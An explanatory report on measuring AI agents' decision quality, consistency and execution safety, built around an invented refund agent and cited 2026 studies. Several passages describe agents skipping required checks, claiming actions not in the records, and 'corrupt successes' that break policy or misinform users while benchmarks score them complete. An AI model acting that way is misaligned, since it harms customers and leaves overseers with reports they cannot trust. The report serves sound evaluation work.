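A benchmark's grader needs an answer key, but many of an agent's choices don't have one. A customer's photo may show a crack that could be a factory fault or the result of a fall, and the agent still has to pay the claim, refuse it or ask for more evidence. Measuring decision quality therefore requires someone to judge whether the agent chose sensibly, given what it could know and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

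### Good decisions and good outcomes

In decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, a good decision can turn out badly. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes the psychologist Ward Edwards: "A decision is therefore a bet." He thought people should judge a decision by the stakes and the odds.

Suppose the invented refund agent receives a claim that, on the evidence, is 90% likely to be genuine. A wrong payment would cost the retailer $100 and a wrong refusal $20. The expected cost of paying is 10% × $100 = $10, and the expected cost of refusing is 90% × $20 = $18, so the agent should pay, even though one in ten such payments will go to someone who wasn't entitled to it. An agent that pays without opening the order record has made a bad decision, even if the claim turns out to be genuine.

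People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the descriptions were otherwise identical. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. Seven of the eight students asked about it afterwards said that outcomes should not count, but those seven also rated decisions higher when the outcome was good.

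Twenty students is a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart cases with 692 people online and found a larger effect. The effect may have been larger because each person saw only one version, whereas some of the students had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. The bias again appeared even in people who said outcomes should not count. Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is therefore unlikely to be enough, so it is safer to hide it from them.

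Outcomes are still useful evidence in some cases. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome can be a fair reason to suspect a bad decision when nobody knows what the decision-maker knew. This reason applies less to an agent that leaves a full trajectory, because reviewers can read what it saw. People can also learn the odds from outcomes when similar decisions recur. If 30 of 100 claims that looked 90% likely to be genuine turn out to be false, the 90% estimate was too high.

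### How experts can review decisions

The retailer can start by taking a random sample of requests and listing the decision points in each, where the agent could reasonably have acted differently. In a refund request, these might include whether to ask for a photo, which returns rule applies, and whether to pay, refuse or hand the case to staff. Judging each decision separately helps the retailer find what to fix, since an agent may read photos well but apply the wrong rule.

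For each decision, the retailer saves what the agent knew at the time: the customer's messages, the results of earlier tool calls and the policy in force. It should also record what the agent could easily have looked up. Otherwise, an agent that never checks anything would look reasonable, because its choices would fit the little it knew.

Experienced refund staff then read the record up to the decision point, without seeing what happened afterwards or which version of the agent made the decision. Ideally, they write down what they would do before they see the agent's choice. Similarly, three experts independently labelled the same 100 trajectories for *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images. They had the same information as an AI judge but did not see its verdicts. The experts for *ClawTrack* (2026), another agent benchmark, first held a practice session to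 make sure they interpreted the scoring rules the same way.

*Defining Decision Quality*, a teaching guide, lists six elements of a good decision. The decision-maker should understand the problem, know what they want, consider several options, gather the relevant facts, reason well from them and be ready to act on the choice. Most of these apply to the refund agent. For example, a reviewer can check whether it considered asking for a photo before it refused. Reviewers could also use Baron and Hershey's rating scale, which separates close calls from clear mistakes better than a right-or-wrong label does. One of its ratings is "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too".

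At least two people should review each case, so that the retailer can see how far they agree. Raw agreement can mislead when most decisions are right, because two careless reviewers who approve nearly everything will mostly agree. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two reviewers each approve 90 of 100 decisions and give the same verdict on 90 of the 100. By chance alone they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so Cohen's κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so the reviewers' 90% agreement is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

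How much experts disagree depends on the task. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports human agreement of κ = 0.92 on one set of AI answers and 0.56 on another. A third reviewer can settle some disputes. But if experienced staff keep disagreeing about the same kind of claim, the returns policy is probably vague, and the retailer should fix it before blaming the agent. The retailer should also report the disputed cases separately, because an error rate of 4% is hard to interpret if the experts disagree on 10% of the cases.

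Later outcomes, such as the warehouse's inspection of a returned coat, can show whether the experts were right, but they may take weeks to arrive. The retailer can use the experts' ratings in the meantime and compare them with the inspections later. Refusals are harder to check because a customer whose claim the agent refuses may never send the item back. As a result, the retailer learns of wrong payments far more often than wrong refusals. It could ask staff to investigate a random sample of refused claims in full, which costs money but corrects the imbalance.

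### Weighting errors by cost

Once reviewers have found the errors, the simplest summary is accuracy, the share of decisions that were right. Accuracy treats every error as equally bad. Suppose the retailer tests two agents on the same 1,000 requests, of which 700 should be paid and 300 should not.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims refused | 10 | 50 |
| Invalid claims paid | 30 | 5 |
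| Accuracy | 96% | 94.5% |
| Cost of wrong refusals, at $20 each | $200 | $1,000 |
| Cost of wrong payments, at $100 each | $3,000 | $500 |
| Average cost per request | $3.20 | $1.50 |

The last row comes from this formula:

average cost = (wrong refusals × cost of each + wrong payments × cost of each) / number of requests

Agent A is more accurate, but its mistakes cost more than twice as much, so Agent B makes better decisions at these prices. Accuracy can be an even worse guide in extreme cases. An agent that paid every claim would be 70% accurate and cost $30 per request, while one that refused every claim would be 30% accurate and cost $14.

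Which agent costs less depends on the share of requests that are invalid. Agent A refuses 1.4% of valid claims and pays 10% of invalid ones, while Agent B refuses 7.1% and pays 1.7%. If only 100 of the 1,000 requests were invalid, and these rates stayed the same, Agent A would cost about $1.26 per request and Agent B about $1.45. The retailer should therefore calculate the cost using the share of invalid requests it expects in production, which may differ from the share in its pilot.

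The main objection to cost weights is that they are value judgements. The $20 for a wrong refusal might cover staff time and some lost goodwill but leave out the customer's own loss. If a wrong payment still costs $100, Agent A becomes the better choice once a wrong refusal costs more than $62.50. A retailer that counts the money it failed to return to the customer could easily set the cost above that.

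Plain accuracy doesn't avoid the choice of weights, because it gives both kinds of error the same weight. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) lists fit with the organisation's values as one mark of a good decision, so two retailers could reasonably choose different agents from the same results. Managers should set the weights before they see which agent ranks first, and publish the weights at which the ranking would change. If the law entitles customers to a refund, a wrong refusal may also break a rule, and no choice of weights should make that acceptable.

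### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

An agent can also state how confident it is in each decision, which helps the retailer choose what staff should check. Confidence has two separate virtues, calibration and discrimination. To measure calibration, evaluators group decisions by stated confidence, compare each group's confidence with the share it got right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

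calibration error = sum over groups of (share of decisions in the group) × |average confidence − share right|

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

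The Brier score reflects both. With confidence written as a number from 0 to 1, and the result as 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, it is

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

Lower is better. An agent that always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose two more agents each make ten refund decisions and get eight right. Agent C reports 80% confidence in every decision. Agent D reports 100% confidence in the eight it gets right and 90% in the two it gets wrong.

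| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.18 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.162 |

For Agent D, the calibration error is 0.2 × |0.9 − 0| = 0.18 and the Brier score is 2 × 0.9² / 10 = 0.162. The two agents have almost equal Brier scores but opposite faults. Agent D is overconfident, but staff who check every decision below 95% confidence would catch both mistakes. Agent C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help staff find its two mistakes. Agent D's fault is also easier to repair, because the retailer can learn from past cases to treat 90% confidence from this agent as a warning, while no such adjustment can help with Agent C. A real estimate would need far more than ten decisions.

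For a task with several steps, evaluators also have to choose how to turn the agent's confidence in each step into a single figure. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) compares using the last step's confidence, the lowest of any step and the average. If the refund agent is 95% sure who the customer is, 60% sure what the photo shows and 95% sure of the amount, these methods give 95%, 60% and 83%. On a test of simulated household tasks, a standard agent's calibration error was 0.306 using the last step and 0.255 using the lowest. Using the lowest makes sense for refunds too, since one wrong step can make the whole decision wrong.

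### When choices change but stated confidence doesn't

A model can state its confidence accurately and still make bad choices. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, August 2026) tested whether professional-looking data leads models to answer questions that nobody can answer. It asked twelve models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 40 questions about whether a share price would be higher ten trading days later. Half of the prices rose, and all the dates fell after the models' training data ended. A model could give a probability, call a web search that could not return future information, or decline. Aggarwal treats declining as the right choice and any answer as a commitment.

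Models committed 6.5% of the time when given only the question, 14.8% when also given two past prices, and 54.0% when given a full panel of market indicators. Their stated probabilities hardly changed, with the average distance from 50% rising from 4.7 points to 7.7.

The extra data in that experiment was real, but a separate test on 24 other market cases compared real data with invented data. Models committed 24.5% of the time when they saw a few real figures, 37.6% with a full panel of real figures and 36.8% with a full panel of entirely false ones. The panel's appearance seems to have mattered more than its content. The models were able to read the panels, since in a related experiment they were 99.9% accurate on questions whose answers were in the data.

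The 48-point rise is less alarming than it sounds because most of the commitments were forecasts close to 50%, which a client might accept as a way of saying that nobody knows. If only forecasts at least 15 points away from 50% count, the rate with the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%. The prompt also asked for a probability only from models that chose to answer, so the 3-point change probably compares about 30 replies to the bare question with more than 250 replies to the full panel. Models also differed widely. In the test with invented data, three Claude models produced most of the effect, and four other models never committed.

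Still, the full panel's forecasts scored worse than always saying 50%, with a Brier score of 0.281 against 0.250. Telling the models to consider first whether the question was answerable cut commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an instruction of similar length to be thorough only cut it to 47.6%. The models could apparently recognise an unanswerable question when prompted to, but often didn't act on it by themselves.

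Evaluators therefore need to audit an agent's choices as well as its stated confidence. The invented retailer could take claims that its records cannot settle, such as a parcel that arrived empty, and add an official-looking but irrelevant courier report to half of them. An agent that pays more often when the report is there has a problem, even if its stated confidence is unchanged. The test should also include claims that the records do settle, because otherwise an agent that never decides anything would get a perfect score.

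### AI models as judges

Expert review is slow, so many teams use another AI model to judge the agent's decisions. How well this works depends heavily on what information the judge is given and what it has to check.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested AI judges on a simulated refund desk, using 100 correct runs and 300 runs with one planted fault each. In 200 of the faulty runs, the customer received the same reply as in a correct run. For example, the agent might have paid the right amount without checking that the customer was eligible. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these 200 runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it had not detected the faults. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the flag rate on the correct runs from the flag rate on the faulty ones.

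The same model did much better when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It caught all 200 of those faults and raised no false alarms on the 100 correct runs. But it usually missed false promises added to the reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that did not appear in the records. It also did worse on mistakes an agent made by itself, flagging only 6 of 13 faulty runs. Mohammadi used small models from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. But even a more capable judge cannot detect a skipped check from a reply that doesn't mention it.

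Sometimes an automatic quality check misses defects because of how a company uses its AI judge. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the automatic quality check caught none of them. Yet in a larger set of 220 conversations, the AI judge had noted suspected bugs in 125. The judge's scoring form had no category for errors such as a wrong cart, and the quality check did not use the scores anyway.

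Judges can also be too strict. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of whether agents follow policies, an AI judge reported violations in 77% of cases and human reviewers in 20%. Only 38 of the judge's 159 reports were right. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, found that one judge scored agents too generously and another rejected too many.

AI judges agreed more closely with people in two other studies, *ClawTrack* (κ = 0.85) and *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026; κ = 0.84 to 0.92 for one agent). Both studies gave the judge specific written criteria for each task, which probably helped. The samples were small, though, and agreement on one set of tasks is weak evidence of agreement on another.

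Judges have their own biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists several, including a tendency to overlook faulty reasoning when the final result is correct, similar to the outcome bias Baron and Hershey found in people. Yang and colleagues found that one of the stronger judges in their study changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of two answers. Asking the same judge several times helped little, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. One weak judge was right 46.3% of the time with a single vote and 48.2% with a majority vote of five.

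If the retailer knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the overall figures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the formula

true share right = (share the judge approves + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

where r is the share of right decisions that the judge approves and s is the share of wrong decisions that it rejects. Staff estimate both by reviewing some of the same cases.

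Suppose r is 90% and s is 70%, and the judge reviews Agent A's 720 payments, of which 690 are right and 30 wrong. It approves 621 of the right payments and 9 of the wrong ones, 630 in all, or 87.5%. Counting every rejected payment as wrong would give 90 errors. The corrected share right is (0.875 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 95.8%, which matches the true count of 30 wrong payments. The retailer should correct payments and refusals separately, because the two kinds of error have different costs and the judge may be better at spotting one than the other.

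The correction is exact here only because the example assumes that r and s are known exactly. If staff had estimated them from 100 right and 100 wrong payments, the 95% margin would be about ten percentage points either way, far too wide to tell Agent A, with 4.2% of its payments wrong, from Agent B, with 0.8%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction can fail when the cases staff reviewed differ from the ones the judge will assess. If a judge approves everything, r + s − 1 is zero and the formula gives no answer.

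A judge this error-prone is more useful for finding mistakes than for counting them. Staff who check the 90 payments it flags, an eighth of the total, would find 21 of the 30 wrong ones. They would still need to check a random sample of the 630 it approved to learn about the other nine.

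## Does the agent succeed every time or only on average?

Expert review usually covers one attempt at each request, but the agent may decide an identical request differently the next time. A model's output is partly random, and a small difference early in a run can change everything after it. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund in three attempts out of five and refuses it in the other two, although the order and the policy are the same each time. An average success rate can't distinguish this agent from one that always gets the same 60% of requests right and the other 40% wrong.

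### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds on at least one of k attempts at the same task. pass^k is the chance that it succeeds on all k. If the agent has a chance p of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then for one task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

and the score for a whole test is the average over its tasks. Researchers first used pass@k for writing code, where a program can test several attempts and keep one that works. *τ-Bench* introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent has to get the same request right each time.

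Agents E and F are two more invented refund agents. Agent E has a 90% chance of success on every request. Agent F always succeeds on the same 90% of requests and always fails on the rest.

| | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | almost 100% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |

Agent F is easier to deploy because repeated tests show where it fails. If all its failures involve orders paid partly with gift cards, the retailer can send those orders to staff and let the agent handle the rest. Agent E may fail on any request, so staff would have to check everything or rely on the agent's stated confidence. Engineers can also reproduce Agent F's failures, which makes it easier to tell whether a fix has worked.

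This advantage depends on the retailer finding the pattern in Agent F's mistakes and acting on it. Until then, Agent F makes as many mistakes as the other agent. If eight different requests arrive at random, each agent has a 43% chance of getting all eight right. Agent F also fails the same kinds of customer each time, and a fraudster who finds a false story that works can use it again.

A high pass@k doesn't help the retailer much, because the agent can't pay a refund eight times and keep the best attempt. A failed attempt also often looks like a success. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) examined 79,853 failed runs on simulated business tasks. In 67% of them, the agent ended the conversation normally, changed at least one record and received no error from its last tool call.

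To estimate pass^k, evaluators run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate in *τ-Bench* is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent succeeds in nine runs out of ten, there are 45 possible groups of eight runs, and nine of them leave out the failed run, so the estimate is 9/45 = 20%. That is rough for a single task, but the errors average out over many tasks. The simpler calculation, (c/n)^k, gives 43% here but is too high on average. On tasks with a true 90% chance of success, ten runs each would give an average of about 55% instead of 43%.

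The test software must restore the original records before each run. Otherwise the refund agent might find the refund from the previous run and rightly refuse to pay again.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also sorts tasks by whether an agent solves them always, sometimes or never, and compares the number of successes on each task before and after a change. The comparison can reveal an improvement from one success in three to two in three, which pass^3 would miss. It takes many runs to establish that an agent always solves a task, though, because Agent E would pass all five of five runs on 59% of its tasks.

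### Scores for consistency and robustness

Outcome consistency measures how far repeated runs agree, on a scale from 0 to 1:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if exactly half succeed. Agent E scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 and Agent F scores 1. The airline agent that approves three refunds out of five scores 0.04 on that request.

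An agent that fails every time also counts as consistent, so the consistency score means little without the agent's accuracy. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page reports that the model, from early 2024, has an outcome consistency of 0.76 on the sound tau-bench airline tasks but succeeds only 20.5% of the time. Testing with few runs also makes an inconsistent agent look more consistent than it is. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average, because its runs sometimes agree by luck.

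Outcome-consistency scores from the first version of Rabanser and colleagues' paper can't be compared with those from the final version. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the original formula gave 0 to every task on which the runs disagreed, so four successes out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36. The overall score was in effect the share of tasks with the same result in every run. Scores on Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* appear to use the original formula. Two agents with 80.8% and 59.2% accuracy both score 0.65, which is 17 of the 26 tasks.

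Robustness is how well an agent copes when conditions change:

robustness = accuracy under the disturbance / normal accuracy

with a maximum of 1. If the invented refund agent decides 90% of ordinary requests correctly, but only 81% when customers word the same requests carelessly, its robustness is 0.81 / 0.90 = 0.9. An agent that falls from 40% to 36% gets the same score, so robustness needs accuracy beside it too.

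### Fifteen models over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks: the 26 sound airline tasks from tau-bench, and GAIA's 165 questions, which require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Each agent was to attempt each task five times. The researchers turned off the setting that adds randomness where a model allowed it, so they warn that agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

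They then altered the tasks in three ways. GPT-4o rewrote each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. The test software renamed data fields and changed date formats. It also added faults, such as time-outs and error messages, to 20% of calls. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the trajectory for broken rules.

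The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability (calibration and discrimination). It rose only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on tau-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The researchers left safety out of the average because good results elsewhere could hide a rare but severe failure.

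The individual measures improved at very different rates. The ranges below come from Princeton's tracker and cover both benchmarks.

| Measure | Lowest and highest agent | Trend in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 to 0.87 | Little improvement |
| Calibration | 0.36 to 0.93 | Clear improvement |
| Discrimination | 0.54 to 0.75 | Better on tau-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
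| Robustness to faults | 0.81 to 1.00 | Near the maximum for most |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 to 1.00 | Near the maximum for most |
| Robustness to reworded requests | 0.76 to 0.96 | Modest improvement |
| Share of tasks with no rule broken | 0.67 to 0.99 | Clear improvement |

Overall reliability has improved slowly partly because robustness, which makes up a third of the score, was high for nearly every agent and had little room to rise. Claude 3 Haiku gets an overall reliability of 0.70 on tau-bench even though it fails about four times in five. The lack of progress in outcome consistency is more worrying because most agents had plenty of room to improve.

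Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their behavior varies more between runs. Most agents chose similar kinds of action each time but took them in a different order. Token use and computing time also varied, especially on GAIA, making costs hard to predict.

Despite the calibration gains, stated confidence was not very useful on tau-bench. Most agents were overconfident, and setting aside their least confident cases improved accuracy no more than setting aside cases at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. With most of these models, a retailer whose staff checked only the low-confidence refunds would have gained little over checking refunds at random.

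The high scores for coping with faults are weaker evidence than they look. In the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. About one fault in ten would remain after these retries, so the agent would encounter a fault in only 2% of calls. An agent that makes 12 calls per task would encounter no faults in more than three-quarters of its tasks.

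Rewording caused more trouble, mainly on GAIA. An agent that misreads a GAIA question may start an entirely different web search. Misreadings have less effect on tau-bench because it offers only a few valid actions. The invented refund agent's job is closer to tau-bench in this respect.

Newer models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation across all models, so a retailer has reason to check amounts separately. The safety results depend on GPT-4o's judgement, and Rabanser and colleagues list human-checked safety measures as future work. The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark, so results could differ with another scaffold.

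### When accuracy is already high

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, June 2026), a study with several of the same authors, found a closer link between accuracy and consistency. It used a corrected version of CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. The best agents already scored close to 100% on its 39 tasks. The researchers ran five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five more times each in the same scaffold. The most accurate agent also had the most consistent results and token use.

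Five agents are a small sample, and some of the link is just arithmetic. An agent with average accuracy a must have an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.74 at 93% accuracy, the average in this study, but only 0.04 at 60%. Highly accurate agents therefore have little room to be inconsistent, while most agents in the larger study had a lot.

The agents passed 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%. Their confidence fell as more of their commands failed, although the number of failed commands didn't correlate with success. No agent's confidence seemed to distinguish right from wrong answers better than guessing, but this result is uncertain because there were so few wrong answers. The tau-bench agents were overconfident, so a retailer can't reuse a confidence threshold from one job in another.

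### Will better models make these measures unnecessary?

Unless an agent never fails, improving its accuracy alone isn't enough, because two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Accuracy on a fixed set of requests also doesn't show what happens when customers word them differently.

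Newer results support their reply. Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 simulated tasks in retail, travel, insurance and workplace support. A program checked the final records, so an agent could not pass just by giving a plausible answer.

| Model | Average success | Tasks solved every time | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
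| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 102 | 347 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

The last three models' average success rates are within two percentage points of each other, but GPT-6 Astra solved more than twice as many tasks on every attempt as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, and more than three times as many as Kimi-K3. GPT-6 Astra is more like Agent F, and Kimi-K3 is more like Agent E. GPT-5.4's average was seven points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, but a company that knew in advance which tasks each model solves reliably might prefer GPT-6 Astra, because it could trust GPT-6 Astra with 231 tasks and GPT-5.4 with only 128.

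The paper reports a pass^20 of 46.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.6% for GPT-5.4. These figures are higher than the 45.6% and 25.2% implied by the counts in the table because Li and colleagues used the simpler calculation, which gives partial credit to a task such as one with 19 successes out of 20.

Some of the inconsistency may come from the test itself. Another AI model played the customer, and an automatic audit of 15 models' runs found that about 6% of the simulated customer's follow-up messages contained claims that its instructions did not support. The rate was 10% in conversations with GPT-5.4 and 2% with Claude Opus 5. Human reviewers disagreed with many of the audit's labels, so the true rates are probably lower. The test also counted technical errors as failures.

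The same data suggest that Rabanser and colleagues' finding about consistency may already be out of date. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 70 tasks every time, and Claude Opus 5 solved 241. OpenAI's progress was less even. GPT-5.2 solved 44 tasks every time, GPT-5.4 solved 128, GPT-5.6-sol solved 82 and GPT-6 Astra solved 231. The two studies used different tasks, so their results are not directly comparable, and Li and colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. A company should therefore measure the model it intends to use.

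An evaluation should also measure consistency separately for each kind of decision. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents analytical tasks in three groups, labelled "go", "divert" and "stop", and ran each task three times. On the "stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, meaning it got each task right either all three times or not at all. Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on "stop" than on "go", and GLM-5.3-Flash was the reverse. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of the 13 agents got none right all three times.

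An agent's average score can stay the same while its results on individual tasks change. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that the average score moved by no more than 0.03 for any model, because gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others. Agents passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of those every time. Results on most tasks hardly varied, so a small group of requests may cause most of the inconsistency a company sees. The share of tasks that varied ranged from 18% for the steadiest model to 46% for the least steady.

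### Does it matter if the agent works in a different way each time?

More consistency is not always better. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is not much use, and a coding agent that tries several approaches may get past an obstacle that would stop a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest that when variety is useful, the measures of how similar an agent's steps are should be left out. This is a good reason to be wary of their overall consistency score, since a third of it comes from the similarity of steps.

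Customers with the same refund claim should get the same outcome, but many of the steps leading to it can vary. The hypothetical refund agent can read the returns policy before or after it looks up the order, but it should check the customer's identity before it opens the account and look for an earlier payment before it sends another.

A score for how similar the agent's steps are between runs can't be used to distinguish these cases. It compares the types and order of actions, so an agent that skipped the identity check every time could get a perfect score. The retailer would do better to list the few steps that must happen in a certain order and count how often the agent misses one.

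## How can the safety of an agent's actions be measured?

An agent that skips an identity check will often cause no harm, because most customers are who they say they are. Evaluators therefore can't judge execution safety from results alone. They have to count unsafe events, including those that did no harm, and decide how severe each one was.

### What to count, and out of what

| Event | Example from the invented refund agent | Divide by |
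|---|---|---|
| Rule violation | It opens an account before checking who the customer is | Times the rule applied |
| Harmful action | It pays a refund twice | Refunds paid |
| Unchecked irreversible action | It emails order details without confirming the address | Irreversible actions taken |
| Near miss | It pays a valid claim without looking up the order | Correct payments |
| Failed recovery | It pays again after a time-out, without checking whether the first payment went through | Errors it encountered |

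Rule violations and harm can each occur without the other. A near miss is a change that turned out right even though the agent skipped a required check. The retailer shouldn't add the rows together, because one event, such as a second payment after a time-out, can belong in several of them.

Each denominator counts the agent's chances to make that mistake, so the five double payments in the pilot came to 1.25% of refunds. A narrower denominator can be more useful for planning. Suppose the payment system timed out on 20 refunds, and all five double payments followed a time-out. The agent then paid twice after 25% of time-outs. If the January rush makes 20% of payments time out, the retailer can expect about 5% of refunds to be paid twice.

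Reversibility depends mostly on the systems around the agent. The retailer can list every tool call the agent can make and record how long staff have to undo each one. For example, staff can reclaim store credit until the customer spends it, but they can't recall an email. Making this list takes an afternoon and needs no test runs.

Near misses are useful because they are usually much more common than harm. Suppose the refund agent skips the identity check on 10% of requests, and one request in 1,000 comes from an impostor. A pilot of 1,000 requests would contain about 100 skipped checks and probably no stolen refund. Over a month of 20,000 requests, the agent would let about two impostors through.

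*PolicyGuide* (2026), a study of how to keep agents within company policy, measured near misses on simulated customer-service tasks that agents had passed. With a simple scaffold, an agent skipped at least one lookup that the policy required for 25.4% of the changes it made in airline tasks and 47.6% in retail tasks. The rate in telecom tasks was 0%, but according to the paper, the check could not distinguish good procedure from bad in those tasks. Evaluators can rely on a rate of 0% only if the check has caught a mistake they planted.

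### What software can check

Software can check anything recorded in a fixed form. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a testing tool for developers, checks whether an agent used only permitted tools, supplied the required details, and took every required step in the right order. In one example, an agent may look up a product only by a direct request. If it searches the catalogue first, it fails the check even if it returns the correct description. The owner of the process has to decide whether the extra search matters.

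Automatic checks can produce long lists of trivial violations. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that checks trajectories for violations of the agent's instructions, including trajectories with a perfect benchmark score. Of the 723 violations it flagged in runs by a Claude model, 449 were messages that combined text for the user with a tool call, which the instructions forbade. Another 11 were sums that the agent did itself instead of using the calculator. A retailer would care far more about a wrong sum than about the message format.

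Software that scores an agent's actions can also check too little. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must follow a long company handbook, agents often carried out a required check and then ignored the result. One looked up who had approved a request, mistook the junior analyst who had approved it for the finance controller, and carried on. Software that only confirmed the lookup had happened would pass this run. It should also compare the approver's identity with a list of people allowed to approve.

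Other questions need a person or an AI judge, such as whether the agent described the returns policy correctly or which price the customer agreed to. The judge also needs the whole trajectory, especially because *HANDBOOK.md* found that the agent's own report was the least reliable part of it.

### Successes that broke the rules

A corrupt success is a task that a benchmark scores as completed although the agent broke a rule or misinformed the user on the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for them in tau-bench's retail and airline tasks. The study, published in March, tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task. Its method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, makes four checks of integrity:

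- policy compliance: the agent's actions followed the rules;
- policy faithfulness: what it told the customer about the rules was true;
- execution consistency: it did what it said it had done;
- data faithfulness: the prices, dates and other facts it gave matched the records.

A success also had to pass two service checks, which covered whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and whether it answered their questions. A success that failed any of the six checks was classed as corrupt.

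| Model and tasks | Success rate | Success rate without corrupt runs | Share of successes that were corrupt | pass^4 | pass^4 without corrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
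| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, meaning the agent completed the task without properly following the procedure. Excluding them cut pass^4, the share of tasks completed in all four attempts, to between 2% and 24%. It also reversed the order of two models on retail tasks, where Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking before the exclusion and lower after it. GPT-5 completed 87% of the retail tasks properly at least once in four attempts but only 24% in all four, so it was evidently able to follow the procedure on most tasks but didn't do so reliably.

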